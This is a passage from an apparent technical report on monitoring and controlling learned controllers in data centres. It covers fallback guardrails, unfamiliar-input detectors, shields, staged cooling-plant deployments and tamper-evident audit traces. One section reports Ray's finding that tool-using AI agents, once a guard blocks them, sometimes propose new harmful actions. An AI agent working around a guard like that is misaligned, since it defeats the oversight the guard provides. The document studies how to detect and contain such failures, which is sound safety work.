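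Saxena and colleagues tested one guardrail on LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a solid-state drive will answer a request quickly. When LinnOS predicts a slow answer, the storage system can send the request to another copy of the data. If LinnOS wrongly predicts a fast answer, the request goes to a slow drive, an error they call a false submit. Their guardrail checks the false-submit rate once a second and turns the model off if the rate exceeds 5%. In their test, average latency was lower after the guardrail turned LinnOS off than when LinnOS ran without the guardrail. They show the improvement in a chart but don't give its size, and one test on one model provides little evidence about the other five properties.

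The published rule turns the model off but has no condition for turning it back on. While the model is off, it produces no new false submits, so an operator cannot use them to judge whether it has become reliable again. The operator could solve this by running the model in shadow mode, recording its predictions without using them.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

An operator may want to switch to the fallback before performance drops, as soon as the policy meets conditions unlike those in its training. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on Pensieve, the video controller. They trained Pensieve on each of six sets of network data and tested it on all six. Two sets came from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and four were synthetic. The fallback was a simple rule that chooses picture quality based on how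 much video is in the viewer's buffer.

Pensieve beat the buffer rule whenever the training and test data came from the same source, but it usually lost on unfamiliar networks. It lost nine of the ten such tests reported in detail, in which it was trained on either the Belgian data or one synthetic set. Sometimes it did worse than choosing the video quality at random.

The researchers compared three signals for deciding when to switch:

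- *Unfamiliar inputs.* A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the training data. It looks at the average and the variation of recent network speeds, and the system switches after three consecutive readings outside the boundary.
- *Disagreement between policies.* Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting weights, each give probabilities for the next action. The system drops the two copies furthest from the average and measures how much the other three differ.
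- *Disagreement between predictions.* Five networks predict the future reward of a single policy, and the system compares them in the same way.

For both kinds of disagreement, the system switches if the variance of the measure over five steps stays above a threshold for long enough. To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set these thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar networks. On those networks, all three did better than the buffer rule but worse than Pensieve alone, because they sometimes switched unnecessarily.

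Rotman and colleagues then tested each version on the 30 combinations of mismatched training and test data. All three improved on Pensieve's worst, average and median scores. Detecting unfamiliar inputs gave the best average and worst-case scores, while disagreement between reward predictions gave the highest single score. Disagreement between policies did much worse, and its average was still below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even on familiar networks and the threshold had to be set too high to detect real problems. This explanation conflicts, at least for Pensieve, with Amir and colleagues' idea that good policies resemble each other.

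The input detector was the best signal for safety and required the least computation. It took less than eight seconds to train and about half a millisecond per decision, whereas each extra copy of Pensieve took about eight hours to train.

A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can still miss a dangerous input that looks familiar. A utilisation reading of 60% looks ordinary even if it is a minute old and the true figure is 90%, so the autoscaler also needs a simple check on the timestamps of its readings. The detector may also raise a false alarm when a sale brings record traffic that the policy is handling well.

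### Predicting violations

A monitor can also learn which patterns of behaviour lead to safety violations. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the researchers who built the search tool STARLA, describes such a monitor. The monitor groups states in which the policy gives similar estimates of the future reward from each available action, which reduces about 425,000 recorded states in the Cart-Pole task to 1,659 groups. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, then predicts from the groups visited so far whether the run will end in a violation.

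The forest also gives a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a violation. An early rule raises the alarm when the upper bound of the interval passes 50%, and a late rule raises it when the lower bound does. The researchers tested both rules on 1,000 runs of each of three benchmark tasks. The violations in the table were predicted with the early rule.

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain Car | Highway driving |
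|---|---|---|---|
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| False alarms, early rule | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Steps left, early rule: average (fewest) | 104.5 (67) | 74.2 (57) | 3.1 (1) |
| False alarms, late rule | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Steps left, late rule: average (fewest) | 83.4 (8) | 50.8 (19) | 3.0 (1) |

The results for Cart-Pole and Mountain Car are excellent, but the highway task is probably closer to a data centre, because other drivers also affect the outcome and the policy sees only part of the road. In the highway task, the monitor missed 19 collisions and raised more false alarms than correct ones. Some of its correct alarms came only one step before the crash. For the autoscaler, one step is 15 seconds, which is too short to start a replica.

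Zolfagharian and colleagues let each run continue after the alarm to see whether the prediction was right. The experiment therefore measures how much time a fallback would have had to act, but not whether it would have prevented the violation.

### Shields

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to calculate a shield from a model of the system. The calculation first marks the states that break the safety requirement. It then marks any state where, whatever the controller does, the surroundings could push the system into a state already marked, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The shield permits only actions that keep the system out of the marked states, whatever the surroundings do.

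A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* replaces any unsafe action the policy chooses. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing controller, but it can interfere with training. If the policy chooses to remove a replica and the shield keeps it, the training program must credit the result to keeping the replica.

Ruling out every possible surge may leave no permitted actions, so some shields accept a small risk, but the total risk can then exceed the stated limit. Suppose a risky action fails 10% of the time, a safe one never fails, and the limit is a 10% chance of failure over four steps. A common kind of shield permits the risky action whenever the risk from that step onward can still be kept within 10%. The policy can then take the risky action four times in a row, with a 34% chance of failure overall. Könighofer and colleagues prefer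 this design because a shield that also counts risks already survived tends to be too cautious and is hard to compute. An auditor should still find out which version an operator uses, because the 10% limit applies to the remaining risk in one and the total risk in the other.

Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling*, built a shield for a simulated cloud that rents out graphics processors. At each step, a learned controller sets the price and the target capacity. Some customers leave when the queue gets long. Others do not mind waiting, so their demand depends only on the price:

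demand that remains = 5.6 ÷ price − 0.5

Each unit of capacity can serve 0.8 units of demand per step. With two units running and a price of 2, the patient customers alone send 2.3 units of demand per step, but the system can serve only 1.6. The queue therefore grows by at least 0.7 at every step, however many other customers leave. The shield prevents this by raising the price to about 2.77, just enough to bring the remaining demand 5% below capacity. It does not change the capacity target.

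The researchers trained one controller with the shield and one without it, for 8,000 simulated episodes each. The shielded controller took no unsafe steps and earned an average return of 339.04, compared with 30.64 for the unshielded one. The higher return is more informative than the absence of unsafe steps, because the researchers counted a step as unsafe if it broke the same inequality that the shield enforces. The shielded controller therefore could not take an unsafe step when the shield could find a high enough price.

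For 30 steps, they also tripled the customers' willingness to pay. The shielded system recovered, while the queue in the unshielded one grew towards its upper limit. But the shield recalculated its safe price from the true new demand throughout the surge. A real operator would have to estimate that demand from readings that might be late. The simulation also has no randomness, and the guarantee applies only once the impatient customers have left.

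If no permitted price is high enough, the shield sets price and target capacity to their maximum, which Yan and colleagues call a best-effort recovery. With the study's figures, this happens when less than about 0.57 units of capacity are running. If no capacity is running, new units take two steps to bring it above that level, and the queue can grow in the meantime.

### Letting the policy adjust an existing scheduler

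An operator can also reduce the need for blocking by giving the learned part less to decide. Many cluster schedulers first filter out machines that cannot run a job, for example because they have too little memory. They then give each remaining machine several scores, add them up and choose the machine with the highest total. In *Learning to Score*, reinforcement learning sets only the weights of eight such scores. The filters stay in place, so no choice of weights can send a job to a machine without enough memory.

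In simulation, the learned weights improved performance by 33% over fixed ones on clusters like those in training, and by 20% on unfamiliar clusters and workloads. Both figures are for the best of five attempts, the first of which always used the fixed weights, so the result could not be worse than the default. On a live cluster, customers' jobs would run during all five attempts, including any that performed worse than the default.

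Orca uses a similar design for congestion control. CUBIC, a hand-written rule, adjusts the sending rate from moment to moment, and a learned model makes slower adjustments.

Such designs prevent only the failures that their fixed parts cover. Weights that strongly favour packing jobs tightly could put every checkout replica on the same machine. Each placement would pass the memory filter, but a single hardware fault would then take down the service. The operator would need another filter to prevent that.

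### False alarms, late alarms and repeated switching

A false alarm can do harm even if the fallback is safe. Hobbs and colleagues report one F-16 pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn off the collision-avoidance system. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In the AWS outage, false alarms from health checks took working capacity out of service.

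Over 5,760 decisions a day, a monitor that raises a false alarm on one decision in 1,000 will do so about six times a day. If real danger arises once a month, there will be more than 170 false alarms for each real one. The operator can require three alarms in a row before responding, as Rotman and colleagues did for unfamiliar inputs. This works well against isolated errors but not against a faulty sensor, which may give wrong readings for hours. It also delays the response by 30 seconds, on top of the minute that a new replica takes to start.

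Returning control to the learned policy too soon can also make the number of replicas oscillate. Suppose demand is 9.5 requests a second, new replicas start without delay, and the learned policy runs eleven of them, at 86% utilisation. The fallback takes over above 85% and adds a replica, which lowers utilisation to 79%. If control returns immediately, the policy removes the replica and the cycle repeats. Both controllers are working as designed, but together they break the requirement of at most two changes of direction in 30 minutes.

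Hobbs and colleagues call a switch *latched* if the fallback keeps control until a separate condition holds. Keeping the fallback in control for ten minutes each time would slow this cycle, but would still allow five or six changes of direction in half an hour. The operator could also limit handovers, so that after the second one the fallback stays in control until an engineer has found the cause.

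Several guardrails together can produce the same kind of cycle. Saxena and colleagues warn that the response to one violation may cause another. At the shop, a guardrail on utilisation might add replicas that a guardrail on cost then removes.

The fallback may also depend on the same faulty information as the policy. In Khilji and colleagues' tests, the undamped threshold rule handled late readings far worse than the version of Rossi that keeps learning, so switching to a simple rule when telemetry is late may make control worse. The Kubernetes formula would have been a much better fallback than the threshold rule.

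Even a good fallback can take over too late, for example when the queue is already full of retries. The shop's trace may contain years of good results from the Kubernetes formula, but only from states that the formula itself had reached. To show that the formula can restore the service after the learned policy fails, engineers have to start it in the states that the policy can leave the service in, including a full queue and too few replicas.

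### How blocking changes later behaviour

Suppose the shop first runs a new policy without the limit on removals. At 2 a.m. each night, when demand falls, the policy removes three replicas at once and then does nothing for an hour. An engineer who checks this trace against the limit finds one violation a night and expects the limit, once enforced, to block one action a night.

With the limit, the check blocks the removal and the replica count stays the same. If the next reading is also the same, a deterministic policy makes the same request 15 seconds later. It could be blocked 240 times in that hour, and the shop would pay for three unnecessary replicas the whole time. Another policy that also takes its own last request as an input might, after one block, request the removal of only two. Without the limit, both policies could produce the same trace.

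In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a general version of this result for guards on AI agents that use software tools. The proof compares two systems that behave identically without a guard. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Because the systems differ only after a block, no amount of unguarded trace data can distinguish them, even if the guard's error rate is known exactly.

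Ray also ran 389 tasks with and without a guard. A strict guard prevented 34 harmful outcomes, but 5 tasks that had ended safely without it ended harmfully with it. For a more lenient guard, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the new harmful outcomes as proof that blocking changed what the agents did next, though some could be due to chance if the agents' answers vary between runs. In a larger test of 949 runs, the strict guard blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

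An unguarded trace is still useful up to the first action the guard would have blocked, because until then the guarded system would have behaved the same way. The shop can use many nights of traces to estimate how often a night will include at least one block. It has to run the policy and the guard together to learn how many more blocks will follow, or how fast checkout will be afterwards. Ray recommends paired runs, with and without the guard, for this.

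The same reasoning applies to a trace recorded with the guard in place. If the shop later raises the limit from two removals a minute to four, the old trace can be used to predict the new system's behavior only up to the first request that the old limit blocked and the new one would allow.

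## Staged deployment in cooling plants

Learned policies have controlled real equipment most often in cooling plants, and the best-documented projects introduced them in stages. A typical plant chills water, pumps it to units that blow cold air at the servers, and releases the heat outdoors through cooling towers. The learned controller usually chooses *setpoints*, such as a chilled-water temperature of 42°F (about 6°C), every few minutes, and conventional controllers adjust the equipment to reach them. Even for cooling plants, Ullah and colleagues conclude that evidence from deployments lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

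### What each stage has to show

In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) plan to deploy a learned policy in liquid-cooled data centres in stages. They would train it in a simulator, try it on a small physical test rig, and then run it in shadow mode in a real data centre, logging its choices without carrying them out. The policy would then control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision, and finally more of the plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order and allows full deployment only after the operator has tested both the monitoring and the return to the old controller.

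An operator following this path needs a condition for leaving each stage. Reasonable conditions for a cooling plant would be:

| Stage | What it must show before the next begins | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The policy keeps every temperature limit in hot weather, sudden load changes and equipment failures | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware test | Real pumps, valves and sensors respond as the simulator predicted, and the fallback takes over smoothly | Behaviour at full scale |
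| Shadow mode | Live readings arrive correctly and on time, proposals stay within limits, and engineers can explain large disagreements with the old controller | The effects of the policy's own actions |
| Limited control | The live plant keeps its limits over a range of weather and loads, and staff have practised taking back control | Rare events, and operation without conventional units nearby |
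| Wider control | The limits still hold as the policy takes over more equipment | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

LC-Opt's results all come from the first stage. LC-Opt simulates the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer and measures how often groups of servers stay between 20 and 40°C. The best learned policy kept them in that range 95.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a set of rules, and the cooling towers used 13% less power. The other 4.4% is about an hour a day. Before a hardware test, an engineer would need to know whether the servers were too hot during that hour or merely too cool. The rules may also be a weak baseline, because Naug and colleagues adapted them from a guideline not written for data centres.

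The training algorithm also affected the results. When the learned controller ran only the cooling towers, the servers were in range 79.2% of the time with one algorithm and 44.6% with another. A controller retrained with a different algorithm therefore needs to repeat the stage.

### Shadow mode and advice

Live data contain faults that simulators usually leave out. While preparing to control the cooling of two commercial buildings, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues found stuck sensors, physically impossible readings, and sensors whose units differed from those in the written limits (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Shadow mode lets engineers find such faults before they can affect the plant. It also tests whether the controller is fast enough. Luo and colleagues' controller had one minute to turn fresh readings into a decision.

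Comparing the two controllers' choices can also reveal mistakes in the learned controller's constraints. Luo and colleagues made this comparison regularly during their live trials. Several times they found that the old controller had taken an action that the learned one would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. They then worked with the building-control company to relax those constraints.

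Shadow mode can hide a problem that builds up over several decisions. Suppose a policy always proposes raising the current water temperature by 0.5°F. In shadow mode, nobody carries out the change, so the water stays at 42°F and the log shows a harmless-looking proposal of 42.5°F every five minutes. If the policy controlled the plant, it would raise the temperature by 6°F in an hour. An engineer can check for this problem by running the policy in a simulator from the states recorded in shadow mode.

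Some operators add a stage in which the policy recommends actions and staff carry them out. The plant then responds to the policy's choices, but only those the staff accept, so a good record at this stage is evidence about the policy and the staff together. Before letting the policy act without staff approval, someone has to check which recommendations the staff rejected and whether an automatic limit would have stopped the same ones.

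### Google's move from advice to control

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says that Google reported a reduction of up to 40% in cooling energy that year. Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) says that the operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

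By August 2018, the system was directly controlling cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. A program in the cloud selected the best combination that satisfied the safety constraints and sent it to the data centre.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Three of them show how the system divides responsibility:

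- *Confidence filtering.* The program estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- *Two-layer checking.* The cloud program checks its chosen actions against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checks them again against its own limits before carrying them out.
- *Operator exit.* Staff can leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules take over.

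The other five are continuous monitoring for violations, automatic failover to a neutral state, a smooth transfer during failovers, constant communication between the cloud and the plant, and the ordinary rules as a backup. The second check protects the plant from a failure of the cloud program or a corrupted instruction, but not from a danger that both sets of limits omit.

Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. The system had more training data by then, but comparison with a historical baseline cannot separate the effect of that data from changes in weather or equipment. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the safeguards intervened,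 which would be better evidence of safety than the savings are. The 30% average is also not directly comparable with the 2016 figure of "up to 40%", which is a maximum, and Uptime Institute warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable.

### The DeepMind and Trane trials

The 2022 paper by Luo and colleagues gives a much fuller account of a similar system. DeepMind and Google tested the system with Trane, a supplier of building-control systems, at two cooling plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Neither plant served a data centre, and the paper notes that cooling demand changes more often in commercial buildings than in Google's data centres. The trials are good evidence about the method, but they do not show how safely it would cool servers.

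Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The action constraints had to hold without exception, so the controller discarded any action that broke one. It could not guarantee that the sensor readings would stay within their constraints, because it could only predict them.

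To make the predictions, the researchers trained ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each of up to 100,000 candidate actions, the networks predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value of each constrained sensor over the next 15 minutes. With an upper limit u, the program kept an action only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ u

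Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F. The program adds the standard deviation to the average, so the action passes if the standard deviation is 0.3°F (a total of 44.8°F) but is rejected if it is 0.7°F (45.2°F). Among the actions that passed, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, it favoured a promising action on which the networks disagreed, to learn more.

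The plant could not switch a chiller on and off more than once every two hours, so a 15-minute prediction was too short for deciding how many chillers to run. Engineers wrote separate rules for that decision and left the other settings to the learned model.

The building's operator had to turn on a switch before the plant would accept any of the controller's choices. Control returned automatically to the old rules if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or could not find a permitted action. Either company could also end AI control by hand, and Trane then had to turn the switch back on. The facility managers had never written their constraints down so precisely before, and some combinations left the controller with no permitted action.

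Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days, which gave them similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover because the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each.

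The learned controller used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned those rules before the trials, which made them harder to beat and the result more convincing. The savings were largest in cool weather with low loads. In hot weather with high loads, the equipment was already running near its maximum, so the controller had fewer choices.

The safety result was more modest. The learned controller met the observation constraints "most of the time", about as often as Trane's rules did. Some violations occurred because the limits were too tight for either controller. Each controller ran for only about 45 days at each site, in a season between warm and cool weather, so the results provide little evidence about the hottest week of the year.

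### A log that taught the model to ignore actions

Luo and colleagues trained their models on less than a year of records from Trane's controller, which followed fixed rules and left many settings unchanged throughout. The models predicted the plant's behaviour well. But when the researchers changed an action in the input, the prediction often stayed the same, because the models had learned to rely entirely on the weather, the load and other readings.

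Suppose the log has a water temperature setting of 42°F in 99 of every 100 records and 44°F in the other, and that the warmer setting cuts power from 500 to 480 kilowatts. A model that ignores the setting and always predicts 500 kilowatts is wrong by 20 kilowatts in one record out of 100, so its average error is only 0.2 kilowatts. Despite this low error, the model predicts the same power for every setting, which gives a controller no basis for choosing between them.

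Testing the model on unused records from the same log would not reveal the fault, since those records have the same gap in coverage. Confidence filtering might also miss it. If all ten networks ignore the setting, their predictions will agree for any setting, including a dangerous one.

The researchers found the problem by testing the model's sensitivity with what they call unit tests, after the small automatic checks that programmers write. Each test starts from a recorded state, changes one action and compares the change in the prediction with the change that engineers expect. For example, one test might raise or lower a chiller's setting by half a degree from 42°F, and another might switch off one of two chillers. Two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kilowatts of heat) but less at 800 tons, so a good model has to predict both effects.

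The team eventually had a few dozen such relationships, based on advice from cooling experts and analysis of the records. They combined the results into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, they cut the model's inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs it needed. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, which they accepted in return for a model that responded correctly to actions.

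Some relationships were still missing, such as the effect of the number of condenser pumps, which use a lot of power. The remedy was to train only on records from the learned controller. The log from Trane's controller was about ten times larger, but the learned controller had tried many more combinations of settings. Such records exist only once a learned controller has run the plant, so the first version still has to rely on sensitivity tests, action limits and the fallback. The sensitivity tests cover only effects that engineers already understand.

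The plant can also change after the model has learned it. In one case, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at exactly 45°F in the pipe. But if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until the controller adapted. Luo and colleagues saw sensor readings jump after recalibration, and an operator could reasonably require the controller to return to limited control after such maintenance.

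### 2,000 hours in a production data centre

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. The controller directly set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units. The researchers had no reliable simulator, so they trained it on historical logs. They describe those logs as narrow in coverage because conventional controllers had produced them.

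They addressed this by keeping the policy close to the logged actions and adding knowledge of physics. Training rewards actions with a high predicted value but penalises them for differing from those in the log. It also penalises the model when its forward and backward predictions of how the room changes over time do not match. This should help the model where data are scarce, though a physical rule of this kind gives it no information about a blocked filter or a failed pump.

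Temperature limits enter the reward as penalties. For each sensor in the cold aisles, where air enters the servers, the penalty before weighting is

ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

The penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it. It therefore discourages temperatures near the limit but does not guarantee that the policy will avoid them. Evidence that the rooms stayed cool enough has to come from the experiments.

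The researchers used a physical test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit to compare methods that would have been too risky to try in the data centre. Some of the other learning methods saved energy on the rig but exceeded the temperature limit. In the data centre, the operator let the policy control four of the 11 cooling units in a room at first, then six, and finally all of them.

The experiments lasted about 2,000 hours in total. Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14% to 21% and no violation of any safety or operational constraint. The percentages are reductions in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers', and they exclude the plant that chills the water. In one room, the cooling units used about 24 kilowatts and the servers 550, so the saving was about four kilowatts.

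The largest saving, 21%, comes from comparing 24 hours in November with seven and a half hours on one day in May. The server loads were similar, but other conditions may have differed. In a better comparison, four units ran the learned policy for two weeks in summer and the conventional controllers for the next two weeks. The learned policy used less energy at every level of server load.

The safety record is encouraging but short. If each hour counts as an independent trial, the 3 ÷ n bound for a record without failures gives, over a year of 8,760 hours,

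3 ÷ 2,000 × 8,760 ≈ 13 violations

So the record is compatible with about one violation a month. Neighbouring hours are not really independent, though. If a fault typically lasted all day, the same calculation would allow about 13 bad days a year.

The bound for full control is much weaker. For most of the recorded time, conventional controllers still ran some of the units and could compensate for the policy's mistakes. The paper's main results include only about 79 hours with every unit under learned control. Based on those hours alone, the upper bound is about 330 violations a year. Nothing suggests that the true rate is close to that high, but such a weak bound shows why an operator should not count hours under limited control as evidence of safety at the next stage.

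### Measured results, modelled savings and plans

Meta dealt with the lack of variety in logs differently, by training its policy in a simulator based on the physics of its buildings. The company started from recorded conditions, tried different actions in the simulator, and trained the policy to imitate those with the best results. The simulator also supplied conditions absent from Meta's records.

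In 2021, Meta began a pilot in one data-centre region, in which the policy directly controls how much air the supply fans deliver, but not the temperature or humidity of that air. Meta reports that, over a couple of years, the pilot used 20% less fan energy and 4% less water on average, and that temperatures never went out of specification. The results come from a live site, but Meta does not describe a controlled comparison like the alternating days in the Trane trials. At the time of its report, Meta was rolling the method out to more of its existing data centres and planned to use it in new designs.

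More recently, the cooling software vendor FLUIX AI (2026) announced in June that its system had controlled the cooling of a working data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, for several months without breaching the agreed service limits. This safety claim is based on live operation, but the announced saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day is modelled, and the potential 130 kilowatts of spare power at full scale is a projection.

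The DCVerse platform would repeat the simulation stage before every action. Zhang and colleagues call the design dual-loop control, because one loop connects the plant to a detailed simulation of it, called a digital twin, and the other connects the twin to a collection of learned policies. A decision works as follows:

1. Sensor readings from the plant update the twin.
2. Several policies each propose an action.
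3. The twin simulates the proposals, and the program replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one.
4. The program selects the best action, and an expert can approve it, change it or choose a conservative alternative.
5. The plant carries out the action.

The 2026 paper describes this design but tests the policies only in a digital twin of a real data centre. In simulation, a policy that controlled the air units reduced energy use by 3.08%, and one that also controlled the chilled-water temperature reduced it by 4.09%. Both kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C and the humidity between 30% and 60% throughout.

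The twin's predictions of total cooling power differed from the plant's historical measurements by 1.86% on average, which is more than the difference between the two policies. Such errors partly cancel when both policies run in the same twin, but only if the twin is equally accurate for both. The policy with the larger saving consistently chose colder water than the existing rules, so a good match with historical data is weaker evidence for its result. Zhang and colleagues say that data from rule-based controls have little variety. The sensitivity tests from the Trane trials would be a useful check, ideally run on the real plant with small changes to the water temperature.

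The policies are trained and checked on the same twin, so a policy that exploits an error in the twin will also pass the check. The expert could catch some of these mistakes, but the design makes expert review optional. Decisions come every few minutes, and requiring review of each one would bring back the workload that led Google's operators to ask for automatic control.

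## What an auditor can learn from recorded traces

When a controller acts without anyone approving each decision, its decision trace is often the only detailed record of what it did. An auditor may use that trace months later, perhaps after an outage, to try to answer several different questions, and a trace with enough information to answer one can be useless for another.

| Auditor's question | What the trace can show | What else the auditor needs |
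|---|---|---|
| Is the record complete and unaltered? | Whether anyone edited it after a certain time | A second record from a separate system |
| Did this policy version make these decisions? | Whether the version gives the same answers to the same inputs | The stored policy file |
| Did the controller meet its requirements? | Breaches during the recorded period, if the trace includes the right quantities | Requirements with numbers in them |
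| Why did an incident happen? | The order of events, and any wrong or late inputs | Simulations that change one thing at a time |
| What would the policy do in other conditions? | Very little | Stress tests, proofs and live trials |

### Hash chains

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. With a good hash function, changing one character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same code. A hash chain links the records of a trace through these codes. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, gives the rule for a chain built with SHA-256, a standard hash function H:

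new hash = H(previous hash followed by new record)

For the checkout autoscaler, it would work like this:

1. Every 15 seconds, the recorder writes a record in a fixed format.
2. It joins the record to the previous hash and calculates the hash of the two together.
3. It stores the new hash beside the record.
4. An auditor later repeats the calculation from the first record onwards and compares the results.

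If someone changes "remove three" to "remove two" in record 2,000, the stored hash for that record no longer matches. Liu tested this by altering one number in the first record of a copy of a 100,000-decision trace, and the checking program rejected the copy at step 1.

But Liu deliberately left the old hashes in place. Someone who controls the whole log can edit record 2,000 and recalculate every later hash, and the altered chain will pass. To prevent this, the operator can send the latest hash to an outside party once an hour. The outside party receives 24 short hashes a day and learns nothing about the shop's traffic. Any later edit to the records those hashes cover will conflict with a hash that the operator cannot change.

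The operator also has to decide which fields the hash covers. In an early version of Liu's system, the hash covered a label that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical training steps got different hashes.

### Exact replay

Liu's second check re-runs the simulator. It starts from the recorded random seed, repeats each recorded action, and requires the next state and reward to match the trace exactly. All of the roughly 2.9 million steps that Liu checked passed. Nobody can restart a live checkout service with the same shoppers, so for the autoscaler the auditor can replay only the policy:

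1. The auditor calculates the hash of the stored policy file and compares it with the version in the trace.
2. The auditor feeds the policy a recorded observation, including any earlier readings it used.
3. The policy calculates its action probabilities, which should match the recorded ones.
4. If the policy chooses at random, the auditor repeats the draw with the recorded random number.
5. The result should be the recorded proposal.

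An accurate trace can still fail this replay test on different hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary single precision, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Graphics processors may add a network's terms in a different order from one run to the next. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the controller's action when two actions are almost tied. An auditor should therefore allow a small tolerance and examine near-ties separately. Liu did not test replay across different hardware.

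A match over thousands of varied decisions is good evidence that the named version made them. It isn't proof, because another version that behaves the same way on those inputs would also match.

### Events that never reach the log

If the recorder writes down false readings, the hash chain will preserve them. Liu acknowledges that neither the chain nor the replay can show that the recorded readings were true.

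A chain also doesn't show whether the recorder skipped an event. The autoscaler runs on a fixed schedule, so an auditor would notice if one of the day's 5,760 records were missing. But an engineer's manual change to the replica count follows no schedule, so an auditor couldn't tell from the trace if the record of that change were missing.

Independent capture helps with both problems. Kubernetes can keep its own log of changes to the replica count, the load balancer counts requests, and the hosting company's bill shows how many machines ran. An auditor can check that every change in the Kubernetes log has a matching record in the trace. To hide a removal, someone would have to falsify both systems' records consistently, which is much harder if different teams or companies run them. But two logs that copy their utilisation figure from the same faulty sensor are not independent, and will agree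 even though both are wrong.

### Whether the evidence is sufficient

A complete, unaltered trace may still lack the information needed to support a particular safety claim. Solozobov (2026) studies this problem for AI agents that use software tools in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*. Evaluators may report that an agent resisted an attack but keep little more than a success flag. Solozobov cites earlier work finding that agents' logs often omit or barely describe errors, retries, fallbacks and approvals, the events an auditor of the autoscaler would particularly want to see.

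Solozobov's program checks twelve fields and gives each trace a score from 0 to 1. Four sets of traces that looked similar scored between 0.458 and 0.833. No scored trace contained everything an evaluator would need to re-run a decision under changed conditions, such as different permissions. In an artificial example of a release check, extra logging raised a score from 0.542 to 0.667, which was enough to pass.

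The study is exploratory. It used existing traces, only one real evaluation framework and no infrastructure controllers. A single score can also mislead, because a trace missing just one field may be unable to support a claim. Suppose the shop says that its policy has never *proposed* removing more than two replicas in a minute. A trace with every field except the proposed action would score well but could not support that claim. The auditor should therefore start from the claim and list the fields needed to support it.

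### An audit after an outage

Suppose checkout requests start failing at 18:04 and the service recovers three and a half minutes later. Each replica handles one request a second, and a new replica takes a minute to start. The operator says that requests rose from eight a second to 26 and that the autoscaler followed its rules. The auditor has the decision trace, the Kubernetes log and the load balancer's log, which marks retries.

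| Claim | Query | Finding | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace is complete | Count the records from 18:00 to 18:10 and match the replica changes to the Kubernetes log | All 40 records are there, and every change appears in both logs | Events that neither system records |
| Policy 52 was in charge | Feed the 40 recorded observations to the stored policy | It proposes the recorded action every time | Whether another version would have done the same |
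| The autoscaler removed at most two replicas in any 60 seconds | Count the removals in every 60-second window | The highest count is two | Whether the limiting code would have blocked a third |
| The surge was too large for the utilisation limit to apply | Count first attempts separately from retries | First attempts rose from eight a second to twelve, so the limit did apply | How many shoppers gave up without retrying |
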